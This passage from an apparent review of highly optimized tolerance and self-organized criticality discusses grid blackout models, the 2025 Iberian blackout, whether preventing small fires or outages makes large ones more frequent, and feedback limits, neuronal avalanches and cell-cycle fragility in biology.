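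Another difficulty is that the simulated grid takes about 20,000 days, or 55 years, on the slow timescale to reach a steady state. Carreras and colleagues then collect statistics for another 80,000 days. They acknowledge that a real grid may never reach a steady state. Over 55 years, changes in technology, regulation and the sources of power could easily shift the critical loading.

### The HOT reading

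In their first letter on HOT, Carlson and Doyle argued that grids are even more structured than roads, with many layers of control and extensive feedback. A model of generic interacting parts may therefore be less accurate than a coarser one that correctly represents the disturbances and the unusual features of the design. One such feature is the relay, which protects equipment very well against ordinary faults but adds to the load on other lines each time it disconnects one.

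Stubna and Fowler (2003), in *An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts*, fitted the PLR model to 15 years of outages on the western grid. They assumed that blackouts spread along one dimension, which gives α = 1. The model closely matched the power lost but not the number of customers affected.

Stubna and Fowler suggested that a grid cannot be optimal for both power lost and customers affected, because a megawatt may supply part of a factory or several hundred homes. They therefore modified the model to allow some resources to be in the wrong place, and this version fitted both sets of data reasonably well.

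The explanation is sensible, but the modification makes the theory harder to refute. If a good fit supports optimization and a poor fit shows that engineers optimized imperfectly, data on blackout sizes can hardly count against HOT. Testing the modified model requires independent evidence of where resources are misplaced, such as lines with far more spare capacity than their likely failures justify.

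The longer record fits the basic PLR model better. Its western exponents of 0.98 for power and 0.92 for customers are both compatible with 1, although they describe only the tail, and Stubna and Fowler fitted the smaller blackouts too. The remaining problem is that the match with α = 1/d that Manning and colleagues report for outages depends on choosing one dimension (d = 1). A grid covers a map, which would suggest two dimensions and an α of 0.5, and failures that jump across the network don't fit either description well. Stubna and Fowler also had difficulty determining how the resources needed depend on the size of a blackout.

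An exponent near 1 is consistent with some forms of self-organized criticality, because a grid that repeatedly sweeps through its critical point would have the same exponent.

### Why OPA is a hybrid

Hohensee (2011), in *Power law behavior in designed and natural complex systems*, contrasts HOT, as systematic top-down design, with SOC, in which a grid changes through rising demand and decentralized repairs. OPA contains elements of both. As in SOC, its overall loading comes from feedback without anyone choosing it. But its engineers strengthen the lines that overloaded, so extra capacity accumulates where trouble has been common, which is how a HOT forester places firebreaks. Setting the generators each day is also an explicit optimization, although it minimizes the cost of running today's grid and doesn't account for the risk of future blackouts.

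Grid upgrades make the comparison with a sandpile incomplete. An avalanche removes a sandpile's excess load, but a blackout only reveals which grid components were weak, and people decide afterwards what to strengthen. Two simulated grids with the same average loading can therefore have different patterns of capacity, depending on which lines failed in the past.

Unlike Carlson and Doyle's forester, OPA's engineers don't know the probabilities of different faults, and they protect the grid only against failures it has already had. Carreras and colleagues noted in 2004 that repairs aimed at known failures could leave a grid vulnerable to unexpected ones. This vulnerability resembles the hypersensitivity of HOT systems, but it comes from learning by experience instead of from an optimal plan. In some OPA simulations, measures that suppressed small blackouts also eventually made large ones more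 frequent.

A real grid resembles OPA more closely if its engineers mostly strengthen lines after blackouts, because this feedback should keep returning the grid to near its critical loading. If they mostly act on forecasts, they can add capacity before the grid reaches that loading. Carreras and colleagues recognize that engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less strongly than to real ones. OPA combines all these responses into one rule, so it can't be used to determine how much foresight would keep a grid away from its critical point.

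Randomly exchanging capacity between lines in a simulated grid, as in the rearrangement test suggested for forests, could show how much the pattern of upgrades matters. For a fair test, the exchanges would have to be between lines that normally carry similar amounts of power, because swapping the capacities of a main line and a minor one would cripple almost any grid.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

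Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power at 12:33, Spanish time, on 28 April 2025. In its factual report of October 2025, an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes a cascade in which generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. This is very different from the cascade in OPA, where lines overload one after another.

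In the preceding half hour, operators had noticed two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. They reduced exports to France and connected more lines within Spain. This calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded high-voltage lines tend to push voltage up.

Shortly after 12:32, the voltage rose again and generators in southern Spain began to disconnect. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. Many solar and wind plants could not counteract the rise, because their operating rules did not require them to adjust to changes in voltage. Losing so much generation then made the grid's frequency fall. The Spanish and Portuguese grids lost synchronization with the rest of Europe, and protective devices cut the alternating-current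 lines to France. The system collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation.

The grid had defences against several of these problems. Operators had procedures for oscillations, and automatic systems disconnected customers in stages as the frequency fell, the standard response to a sudden loss of generation. Those systems worked but could not prevent the collapse, and disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. The defences were much weaker against a rapid rise in voltage that disconnected generators across a wide area. According to the panel, no earlier blackout in continental Europe's connected grid had involved this kind of cascade.

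This sequence fits the "robust yet fragile" part of HOT well. Measures that worked against familiar disturbances made an unfamiliar one worse, and devices that protected individual generators helped bring down the whole grid. But it is not evidence that anyone had optimized the grid, because gaps in voltage control could equally result from rules that failed to keep up with the growth of solar and wind power.

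OPA could not have represented the blackout, because its simplified calculation of flows assumes the same voltage everywhere. Its measure of stress would also have been misleading, since lighter loading makes lines safer in OPA but contributed to the danger in Spain. A broader version of SOC could still apply if the relevant margin was the ability to control voltage and operators had let it shrink because nothing went wrong. To test this, investigators would need to know how the margin changed over the preceding years and whether smaller voltage incidents had led operators to restore it.

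## Does preventing small failures make large ones more likely?

Grid operators deal with most overloads before any customer loses power, and fire crews put out most fires while they are small. Critics of both practices argue that preventing small failures makes large ones more likely. This can mean either that large failures become a bigger share of the failures that remain, or that they happen more often than they would without prevention. People often treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second, which is stronger.

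### A larger share or a higher rate

Suppose a region has 1,000 fires a year, of which 10 are large. If crews stop 90% of the small ones, 109 fires remain, and the share that are large rises from 1% to about 9%. But the region still has 10 large fires a year.

Average fire size is just as misleading. If small fires burn 1 hectare and large ones burn 1,000, stopping small fires raises the average from 11 hectares to 93, even though the total area burned falls by 8%. Only a rise in the number of large fires per year would support the strong claim. But one extra large fire a year would more than cancel the benefit, because the crews saved only 891 hectares by stopping small fires.

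Prevention could raise that number for three reasons. Small failures may release fuel or load that otherwise builds up until a large failure releases it. Operators or investors may respond to a good record by using up the safety margin that produced it. People may also lose the practice or information that small failures used to give them.

### Suppressing cascades in a sandpile

The stored-fuel mechanism is easiest to see in a sandpile, where load leaves only through cascades. In *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013) studied a sandpile on a network in which each node has three neighbours. A node that collects three grains topples and sends one to each neighbour, and each grain has a small chance of disappearing on the way. A controller cannot change the network or the chance that a grain disappears, but can influence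 whether each new grain lands on a node that already holds two and so starts a cascade.

If 5% of moving grains disappear, each toppling removes 0.15 grains on average, so the pile needs about 6.7 topplings for every grain added, whatever the controller does. If fewer grains start cascades, those cascades have to be larger.

The table uses the approximate size distribution that Noël and colleagues give, a power law with α = 0.5 and an exponential cutoff. The middle row is close to the case without control.

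| Share of grains that start a cascade | Mean cascade size | Cascades per million grains | With at least 1,000 topplings | With at least 10,000 topplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.7 | 990,000 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 13 | 500,000 | about 110 | fewer than 1 |
| 5% | 133 | 50,000 | about 900 | about 130 |

The strong claim is true in this model. When the number of cascades is cut by 90%, cascades of at least 1,000 topplings become about eight times as common, and cascades of at least 10,000 occur regularly. Noël and colleagues also found in their simulations that suppressing cascades made the tail of the size distribution heavier, while deliberately triggering them made it lighter.

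Triggering cascades helps only if large cascades do disproportionate damage. If damage is proportional to the number of topplings, control makes no difference, because the average number of topplings per grain is always the same. Even when triggering helps, the controller should not trigger as many cascades as possible, because it has to weigh the benefit against the value of quiet events. In one of their examples, each quiet event is worth 1 and the damage from a cascade grows as its size to the power 1.3, and the best policy is to let about 24% of grains start a cascade. In another, each toppling beyond the first 1,000 does about 17 times as much damage as each earlier one, and the best share is about 38%. Both shares are lower than in a pile without control, so moderate suppression is worthwhile in these examples but near-total suppression is not. When large cascades do still more damage,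 the best share rises.

Earlier work by Cajueiro and Andrade had also used small avalanches to prevent large ones. *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models* describes triggering small avalanches at sites close to toppling, which made very large events less likely but had its own drawback. *Controlling self-organized criticality in complex networks* applies the idea to a share of the nodes with the most connections. In such schemes, the controller must know which nodes are nearly full, and Noël and colleagues note that these nodes become hard to find when they are rare.

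A controller who could remove load without a cascade would do better. Raising the share of grains that disappear in transit from 5% to 10% would halve the average number of topplings. In a forest, thinning trees or clearing brush removes fuel without a fire.

### What HOT predicts

HOT gives a different answer because nothing builds up between disturbances in its basic models. In the PLR example with three classes, 90% of disturbances belong to the common class, and the rare class causes a loss of 13.49 each time. Suppose a campaign prevents nine out of ten common disturbances and has no effect on the others. The designer can then reduce the largest loss by moving protection to the rarer classes. The best amount for each class is proportional to the square root of its frequency, so the rare class's share of the budget rises from 7% to 14%, and its loss falls from 13.49 to 7. The designer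 could cut the budget by almost half before the rare loss exceeded its old value.

The result is worse if the extra protection for the common class comes from the rare class. Moving 3% of the original budget this way lowers the common loss from 1.42 to 1.36 but raises the rare loss from 13.49 to 22.65. The average loss rises by only about 2%, and in 99 disturbances out of 100 the designer sees an improvement or no change. Rare disturbances are no more frequent than before, but they do more damage, and losses above 20 now occur for the first time.

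SOC predicts that preventing small failures makes large ones more likely whenever cascades are the main way for load to leave the system. HOT predicts this only when the prevention takes resources away from protection against rare disturbances. Deciding which prediction applies requires finding out what happens to the fuel, load or budget after a small failure is prevented.

### Wildfire suppression

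Richard Minnich's *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Northern Baja California* (1983) used satellite images from 1972 to 1980 to compare fires on both sides of the border between California and Mexico. US agencies had fought fires for most of the century, while fires in Baja California had mostly burned without interference. In chaparral, a dense shrubland, similar amounts of land burned on both sides, but California had fewer and larger fires. Minnich concluded that suppression had allowed fuel to build up over wide areas. Sand builds up in a similar way when a controller suppresses cascades in a sandpile.

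Jon Keeley, C. J. Fotheringham and Marco Morais (1999) challenged that explanation in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes*. In California's fire records since 1910, they found that brushland fires had become neither less frequent nor larger, and that the area burned had not declined. They suggested that a growing population had started more fires and that suppression had offset the increase. They also found that large fires did not depend on old fuel.

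That last result is the most damaging to the stored-fuel argument, which assumes that a small fire today leaves a patch of young vegetation that will stop a large fire later. If strong, dry winds can drive a fire through young brush, preventing the small fire makes little difference. Minnich's comparison is more direct evidence about the number of large fires, but it covers only nine years, and differences in wind or in how people start fires could explain part of the contrast. The longer Californian record is a good reason to doubt that suppression has made large fires more common in chaparral.

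The stored-fuel argument is stronger for dry, low-elevation forests in the western United States. Frequent mild fires used to keep these forests open. Suppression and logging have let small trees fill the gaps, and severe fires have become more common, although ecologists disagree about how much. In cool, high-elevation forests, fires were always infrequent and severe, and fuel was naturally abundant, so suppression has not added much fuel.

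Fire suppression also makes the fires that people experience more severe without any buildup of fuel. Crews can easily put out mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that people experience are mostly severe. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this the suppression bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, and compare it to prescribing too many antibiotics, which leaves only the most resistant bacteria.

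They measured the bias by simulating fires, using the wind, the moisture and amount of fuel, and a fixed slope to calculate how fast each one would spread. Each replicate used 1,000 ignitions. They simulated each ignition under five policies with the same weather, so any difference in outcome came from suppression alone. With 40 replicates at each of 25 levels of dryness, they simulated 5 million fires, and they ran the same number for 25 levels of fuel.

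Under the "maximum" policy, crews reached each fire within an hour. Under the "progressive" policy, they let new fires burn at first and later suppressed intense fires more strongly than mild ones. The table shows how dryness affected the results under no suppression and maximum suppression, and how concentrated the burned area was under average conditions.

| | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
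|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Share of each fire that burned at high severity | baseline | more than twice the baseline |
| Growth in burned area as the climate dries | 1.8% a year | 5.0% a year |
| Time for burned area to double | 39 years | 14 years |

Maximum suppression raised average fire severity as much as another 102 years of drying would have without suppression. Progressive suppression reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by about 17%. This approach is difficult because crews are least able to stop intense fires, and Kreider and colleagues admit that letting mild fires burn is not always safe or practical.

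These results support the claim about shares but not the claim about rates. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces the total area burned. In their model, suppression only shortens the distance a fire travels, so it cannot make any fire larger or increase the number of fires above any size. Burned area grows faster under suppression because it starts from a lower level and more fires escape control as conditions get drier. It can reach the unsuppressed total but not exceed it.

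Stored fuel could change that conclusion, but the model leaves it out, since no simulated fire affects a later one. With maximum suppression, the model's burned area grew by 3.7% a year as fuel built up at a rate taken from earlier forest modelling. By a rough estimate from these figures, if suppression initially cut burned area by 90%, this growth would bring the total back to its original level after about 63 years. Any increase beyond that level would support the strong claim, but only if fuel kept accumulating at the same rate and no one removed it.

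Suppression can even reduce large fires' share of the area burned. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* simulates Mediterranean landscapes and finds that large fires account for 82–85% of the area burned without suppression, and that firefighting lowers that share. Strong, active firefighting cut the total area burned by up to about 89%, while a weaker strategy, in which crews acted only when an opportunity arose, cut it by about 9%. The difference between these results and those of Kreider and colleagues probably depends on how well crews can stop fires that would otherwise become large.

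### Reliability and safety margins in power grids

A long record of success can tempt people to take more risk. In the branching model, even a small increase in risk can outweigh the benefit of preventing faults. Suppose better maintenance removes 90% of the faults that start cascades, and operators respond by running the grid harder, so that each failure triggers 0.92 others on average instead of 0.90. By the formula given earlier, each remaining fault is 37 times as likely to cause a cascade of about 1,000 components. With one-tenth as many faults, these cascades are still nearly four times as frequent as before.

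In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson tested several ways of preventing blackouts in OPA, the model in which growing demand competes with upgrades to the grid. In one experiment, no line could trip until a minimum number of lines had overloaded. This represented operators who could fix a few overloads but not many at once. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent. This is probably because blackouts prompt upgrades in OPA, so preventing small ones delays the work that would have reduced the load on the lines.

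Newman, Carreras and colleagues examined other measures in *The Impact of Various Upgrade Strategies* (2004). They compared grids after each had settled into a new balance between demand and upgrades, because a measure's immediate effect may differ from its long-term effect.

| Change to the simulated grid | Effect on large blackouts | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Operators fix overloads unless many occur at once | More frequent | Fewer small blackouts |
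| Overloaded lines are less likely to trip | Less frequent | More small blackouts, with little change in the total |
| Lines get upgrades from 80% of their limit instead of 100% | Up to five times less frequent | Less than half as many blackouts in total |
| Every line has a duplicate | Almost 30% less frequent | Little change in the total |

The experiment with upgrades at 80% of the limit can also be read in reverse, as evidence that better components can make the largest blackouts up to five times as frequent. Lines in this version of OPA may fail, and then get upgrades, once their load passes a set share of the limit. More reliable lines don't fail until they reach the limit, so they get no upgrades before then, and the grid settles closer to its maximum load. Newman, Carreras and colleagues present their study as an initial survey, and the result depends on their rule for upgrades. It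 is still a clear example of the strong claim because large blackouts become more frequent, not just a larger share of all blackouts.

The same experiments contain an example of the weaker claim. Once the margin reached 20–30%, widening it further mainly removed small blackouts, so the average blackout became larger even though the number of blackouts kept falling. An operator who judged the grid by average size would have wrongly concluded that it was getting worse.

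Growing demand can use up the safety margin that a duplicate power line provides. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 80 MW and has 10 faults a year, so customers lose 80 MW ten times a year. If a second identical line is added, either can carry the whole load when the other fails, so a single fault no longer cuts anyone off. New customers then use the spare capacity until the pair carries 160 MW. Now a fault on either line overloads the other, and customers lose 160 MW twenty times a year. Newman, Carreras and colleagues warn that social and economic pressure to use spare capacity could leave a grid more vulnerable than it was before the duplicate lines were added.

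Dobson and colleagues likewise hold that economic pressure to make full use of the grid helps push it towards a critical point. OPA represents this pressure through growing demand. It does not include operators becoming complacent after a few quiet years, so its results support the argument that margins shrink but provide little evidence of how often people shrink them because of past success.

### Lost practice and lost information

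Small failures can show where a system is weak. Without them, a manager may give up protection that is still needed, as the "hares" of Zhou and colleagues did.

But engineers can also get this information by measuring loads directly. Newman, Carreras and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which lines to upgrade. In one, engineers strengthened the lines that had failed in a blackout. In the other, they checked every line's load daily and strengthened any line that had entered the safety margin. Both methods reduced the frequency and size of blackouts by about the same amount, with daily checks doing slightly better. Preventing a failure therefore need not hide the underlying weakness, as long as someone measures the load and acts on the result. Direct measurement works less well for weaknesses nobody has thought to measure, such as hidden relay faults.

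The evidence on lost practice is weaker. Kreider and colleagues argue that people who see only extreme fires are less likely to value mild ones or support managers who let them burn. The public would then demand that crews put out even more mild fires, which would strengthen the suppression bias. The argument is plausible, but their simulations cannot test it because they include no people. To show that lost practice makes large failures more frequent, researchers would need to compare crews or operators who face the same hazards but have handled different numbers of small failures.

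### When prevention is simply good

Preventing small failures does no harm when nothing accumulates as a result and people keep their safety margins. Putting out a kitchen fire, for example, adds no fuel to the kitchen, so the homeowner is better off unless the success leads them to remove the smoke alarm.

Fuel doesn't accumulate in the fire model of Petrovic and colleagues. Burned land doesn't regrow during the simulation, and land that crews save becomes no more flammable. Firefighting raises α in this model, so large fires become rarer both in number and as a share of all fires. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, cuts the share of fires that grow 1,000-fold from about 3.2% to 0.8%. The model works well for describing what crews achieve during a single fire, but it cannot show what happens to the same forest decades later.

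Where fuel or load builds up, managers can often relieve it by thinning a forest, burning it deliberately in mild weather, or upgrading power lines before they fail. The strong claim that preventing small failures makes large ones more likely is therefore most credible for systems where only cascades relieve the buildup, which describes a sandpile better than most forests or grids. To find out whether prevention is backfiring, managers need to track the number of large failures per year and the amount of fuel or spare capacity. A rising share of large failures is not a reason to stop preventing small ones, but growing fuel or shrinking spare capacity is a warning even if no large failure has happened yet.

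## Living systems: robustness, efficiency and criticality

Organisms should be a good place to look for highly optimized tolerance, because natural selection can supply the optimization that wild forests seem to lack. Carlson and Doyle name biology, along with engineering, as the main motivation for their theory. Their lattice models have no minimum fragility for a given yield, but control theory sets a minimum for systems regulated by feedback, as cells are.

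### The limit on feedback

Feedback corrects a quantity after measuring it, so the correction can come too late. Suppose the water in a shower takes ten seconds to respond to the tap. A person can easily correct a slow drift in temperature. But if the temperature swings up and down every 20 seconds, each correction arrives after the swing has reversed and makes the next swing larger.

Engineers measure this effect with the sensitivity |S(ω)|. For a disturbance that repeats at frequency ω, it is the size of the response with feedback divided by the size without it. Bode's integral limits how low the sensitivity can be across all frequencies together:

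(1/π) ∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω ≥ 0.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback damps disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the total amplification must be at least as large as the total damping. If feedback halves disturbances across one band of frequencies, it could double them across another band of the same width, or make them about 7% larger across a band ten times as wide. Engineers compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another. *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) explains that the integral holds for any linear controller that stabilizes the system and cannot respond to future values. Making such a controller more complex can therefore shift the amplification to other frequencies but cannot eliminate it.

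A good controller puts the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare, much as a HOT forester puts the largest stands where sparks are rare. But Bode's integral also applies to feedback that nobody has optimized. It explains why regulation must make a system more sensitive to some disturbances, but it doesn't show that selection determined which ones, and it doesn't predict a power law in losses.

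### Spending energy to make energy

Cells use glycolysis, a series of reactions that break down glucose, to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. The pathway consumes two ATP molecules in its early steps and makes four in its later ones. Chandra and colleagues simplify it to two reactions. In the first, the enzyme phosphofructokinase (PFK) consumes ATP to make an intermediate. In the second, pyruvate kinase (PK) uses the intermediate to make more ATP than the first reaction consumed. ATP inhibits both enzymes, so production slows when ATP is plentiful.

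Glycolysis uses ATP before it makes any. When the cell's demand rises and ATP falls, the enzyme PFK speeds up, which lowers ATP further before the extra output arrives. If this regulation is strong or the later reaction that makes ATP is slow, the pathway overcorrects and ATP levels oscillate.

Let h be the strength with which ATP inhibits PFK, g the strength with which it inhibits PK, and k the rate of the second reaction, which rises with the amount or efficiency of its enzyme. In the standard version of the model, a lasting rise in demand changes ATP by

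fall in ATP = rise in demand / (h − 1),

with both as percentages of their normal values. The pathway is stable only if

0 < h − 1 < k + 2g.

Suppose k = 3 and g = 0. At h = 2, a 10% rise in demand lowers ATP by 10%. At h = 3, it lowers ATP by only 5%, but ATP fluctuates more before settling. At h = 4, the fall would be 3.3%, but the pathway has reached the limit of stability and oscillates indefinitely. Using less enzyme also makes the pathway less stable. At h = 3, cutting k from 3 to 2 brings it to the same limit.

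A cell can move the limit by making more enzyme, which takes material and energy, or by using a more complex PK that responds to ATP.

| Rate of second reaction, k | Inhibition of PK, g | Limit on the fall in ATP after a 10% rise in demand | Lowest possible peak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.3% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2% | 1.4 |

The limit in the third column assumes that PFK responds to ATP with a fixed strength h. The last column is more general, because it holds for any linear, stabilizing feedback from ATP to PFK, however complex. Chandra and colleagues prove that the sensitivity must reach at least

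(k + p) / |k − p|

at some frequency, where p is the rate at which a small disturbance would grow if PFK did not respond to ATP. They also prove a stricter form of Bode's integral, in which frequencies much higher than k count for little. The cell therefore can't spread the amplification thinly over high frequencies, and a slow second reaction leaves it an even narrower band.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that the oscillations serve no purpose and are a side effect of the conflict between efficiency and robustness. Cells can avoid them, and seem to do so. Most estimates of the real values satisfy h − 1 < 2g, which makes the pathway stable however slow the second reaction is. This safety margin requires a more complex enzyme, which appears to have evolved in this case.

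Feedback from the intermediate products can relax the limit, although this lowers efficiency. Organisms can also get around it by preparing for disturbances they can predict. Circadian clocks, for example, let them prepare for the regular changes of day and night.

To test the theory, Chandra and colleagues chose conditions in which yeast should be especially prone to oscillate. They grew cells in ethanol, which lowered the levels of the enzymes for the intermediate reactions, starved them briefly, and then switched them abruptly to glucose without oxygen. Some of these cells fluctuated with a period close to the 36 seconds known from yeast suspensions and then settled down, while cells grown in glucose did not fluctuate. No individual cell kept oscillating under any of the conditions the researchers tried. Other researchers had seen spontaneous, sustained oscillations only in extracts from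 broken cells and in dense suspensions.

The experiment is good evidence about where the weak point lies, because the researchers derived the dangerous conditions from the theory and then created them. It is weaker evidence about the exact limit, because Chandra and colleagues consider their model too simple for precise predictions, and changing growth conditions alters much more in a cell than k.

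### Specialists and rare events

Evolution kept a safety margin in glycolysis, but selection can also remove protection. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the short-sighted "hares" lost their barriers against rare sparks, while the "tortoises" kept theirs. Both types survived when each had reserved places in the population. Otherwise, one type took over within about ten generations, and which one did so depended mostly on luck in the starting layouts. Tortoises persisted indefinitely after taking over, whereas hares evolved faster and packed in more trees until a single spark in an unprotected region killed them all.

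Zhou and colleagues also describe a version, unpublished at the time, with separate habitats. Where sparks were concentrated in one region, the lattices evolved into specialists with barriers in that region. Where sparks were equally likely everywhere, they evolved into generalists with a roughly even grid of barriers. Generalists could migrate into the specialists' habitat, but they did worse there until a rare spark drove the specialists extinct. The generalists then took over, their descendants evolved into specialists, and the cycle began again.

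Protection can disappear this way even if it has only a small disadvantage. A COLD forester gives up less than 2% of the yield to avoid the largest fires. Suppose an organism with similar protection left 2% fewer offspring than an unprotected rival. If the two types started in equal numbers, the rival would be about seven times as numerous after 100 generations. If disasters come only once in 1,000 generations, the protected type may die out before one arrives.

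These simulations show that mutation and selection are enough to produce HOT layouts, and that the layouts' fragility depends on how far back past events still affect selection. They don't show how often real organisms evolve this way, since the skewed distribution of sparks and the threshold for death are assumptions. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of extinctions in which many of the traits that made species vulnerable involved specialization. They also speculate that large meteor impacts are so destructive to life on the Earth's surface because they are rare enough for vulnerable specialists to evolve between them. Microbes deep underground might survive the same impacts or even benefit from them.

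Supporters of SOC had instead explained mass extinctions by proposing that ecosystems evolve to a critical point, where interactions between species can cause extinctions of any size without an outside shock. Zhou and colleagues object that in their model, lattices that start at the critical density evolve away from it. To make the model evolve towards that point, they would have to reduce each organism's genome to a single number, the density of trees, and place the trees at random in every generation. Real organisms inherit much more structure. The objection counts against the idea that evolution generally leads to criticality, but selection could still favour criticality in a particular organ where it was useful.

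### Neuronal avalanches

The brain is the main candidate for criticality among living systems. In *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits*, Beggs and Plenz (2003) studied slices and cultures of rat cortex on a grid of 8 by 8 electrodes. They divided time into short bins and counted a run of active bins between two silent ones as an avalanche. Its size was the number of significant voltage changes the electrodes recorded. According to *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, the cultures were spontaneously active, but the slices stayed silent until the researchers stimulated them with drugs.

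*Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* gives the resulting density exponents as about 1.5 for size and 2 for duration, so α is 0.5 for size and 1 for duration. These are the values for critical branching, and Beggs and Plenz also estimated directly that each active site triggered one other on average. The match is more specific than the one for fires or blackouts because it involves three quantities.

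The statistical support is also stronger than for many other proposed power laws. In *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011) found that a power law, with or without an exponential cutoff, fitted avalanche sizes significantly better than exponential, lognormal and gamma distributions. They also report that the largest avalanches grow with the size of the system, as expected at a critical point. Shuffling the recorded activity in space and time destroys the power law, and so do drugs that disrupt communication between neurons.

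A critical brain could have several advantages. If each active neuron activates 0.9 others on average, only about 35% of a signal's strength remains after ten steps. At 1.1 the signal grows 2.6-fold, and at the critical value of 1 it keeps its strength on average. In simulations, Beggs and Plenz likewise found that a value of 1 gave the best transmission of information without runaway activity. Poil, Hardstone and colleagues (2012) list further benefits: response to the widest range of stimuli, the largest storage capacity and the greatest computational power.

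If these benefits are real, the critical state would be an optimum, as it is for a forester who can adjust only the density of a random forest. In the brain, optimization would then lead to criticality rather than be an alternative to it. We would still learn little about catastrophic failure from the brain, because a large neuronal avalanche is normal activity, not a loss. The danger is runaway excitation, and a brain exactly at the critical point would have no margin against it. This may be one reason to prefer the view, described in Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point* (2018), that brains work best near the critical point but not exactly at it.

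Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe have objected that noise can produce similar statistics without criticality. If the recorded voltage wandered like a random walk, for example, the periods it spent above a detection threshold could have power-law durations with α = 0.5. This differs from the duration exponent of 1 that Beggs and Plenz suggested, but the example shows that a power law alone is weak evidence of criticality. The shuffling test rules out electrodes that vary independently, but it does not fully answer the objection, because shuffling would also destroy correlations caused by noise that reached many electrodes at once.

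The exponents also depend on how researchers define an avalanche. *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* analyses recordings from electrodes inside human brains. As the time bins became wider, separate bursts merged into larger avalanches, and the estimate of α fell from about 2.1 to 0.3. The power law held over a more than 100-fold change in bin width, which the paper interprets as a sign that the cortex is close to critical. But α matches the branching value of 0.5 only at some bin widths, so researchers need to justify their choice of width independently of the exponent it gives.

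Supporters of the hypothesis have accepted part of this criticism. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen agrees that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise". His team relied instead on the relation between the exponents for size, duration and average growth, which he considered the only true signature of criticality found so far. But that relation can also hold without criticality.

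The hypothesis has become more ambitious. In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, Hengen and Woodrow Shew (2025) ask whether development, learning and the brain's self-regulation all steer it towards the same critical state. National Academies slides based on their work claim that the brain must be near criticality to perform most of its functions. WashU's *A unified theory of the mind* reports that Hengen and Shew have also developed a way to measure a brain's distance from criticality. Researchers could use this measure to see whether brain activity returns after being pushed away from the proposed set point, and whether performance suffers in the meantime, which would be better evidence than another power law. They would also need to specify which phase transition a critical brain would be near, which *Modeling neuronal avalanches and long-range temporal correlations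 at the emergence of collective oscillations* still treats as an open question.

### Looking for fragile points in the cell cycle

HOT instead predicts that a few parts of a well-adapted biological system should be unusually fragile. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) tested this on the network of proteins that controls cell division. They reasoned that if the network is a HOT system, its fragile steps should often be faulty in cancer and make good drug targets.

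The study used three published models of the cell cycle: one of the checkpoint before a cell copies its DNA (G1/S), one of the checkpoint before it divides (G2/M), and one of the whole cycle. For each model, the researchers generated hundreds of versions with randomly altered reaction rates and other parameters. They then calculated how strongly each parameter affected protein concentrations and counted how many parameters accounted for 95% of the total sensitivity.

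| Model | Parameters | Number accounting for 95% of sensitivity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1/S checkpoint | 44 | 29 | about 65% |
| G2/M checkpoint | 40 | 13 | about 32% |
| Whole cycle | 74 | 57 | about 77% |

If every parameter mattered equally, 95% of them would account for 95% of the sensitivity. The G2/M checkpoint depends heavily on a few steps, but sensitivity is much less concentrated in the other two models. The rankings stayed similar whether the researchers varied the parameters by up to 50% or up to 100-fold. This suggests that the fragility comes mainly from how the network is connected, not from finely tuned rates.

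Many of the most sensitive steps involved proteins that drug developers were already targeting. The enzyme CDC25 ranked high at both checkpoints, and several CDC25 inhibitors had slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. The cyclin E/CDK2 complex was prominent at the G1/S checkpoint, and an inhibitor of it had reached early clinical trials. The drug flavopiridol, which blocks several related enzymes, was in 52 active trials.

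Nayak and colleagues conclude that the cell cycle is a HOT network, but they call their comparison of fragile steps with drug targets "anecdotal". They did not count how many drugs target the robust steps, and drugs still in trials have not yet been shown to work. With 29 of 44 parameters on the fragile list for G1/S, a target chosen at random would be on it about two-thirds of the time. Drug developers and modellers also tend to study the same well-known proteins, which would produce some agreement even if the sensitivity calculations were useless.

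Experiments on mice give a more direct test, with mixed results. Deleting both cyclin E genes killed the embryos, but deleting either one caused no obvious abnormalities, and mice without CDK2 were healthy. Nayak and colleagues suggest that other proteins can compensate. This is plausible, but it means that a step that looks fragile in a model can be robust in an animal.

Even a perfect match would show only which steps matter most, and every machine, optimized or not, has some parts that matter more than others. To test HOT, researchers could compare the real network with randomly rewired ones with the same number of proteins and reactions. They would also need to show that the real network withstands common disturbances better than the rewired networks do and is more vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

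### Predicting fragility before observing it

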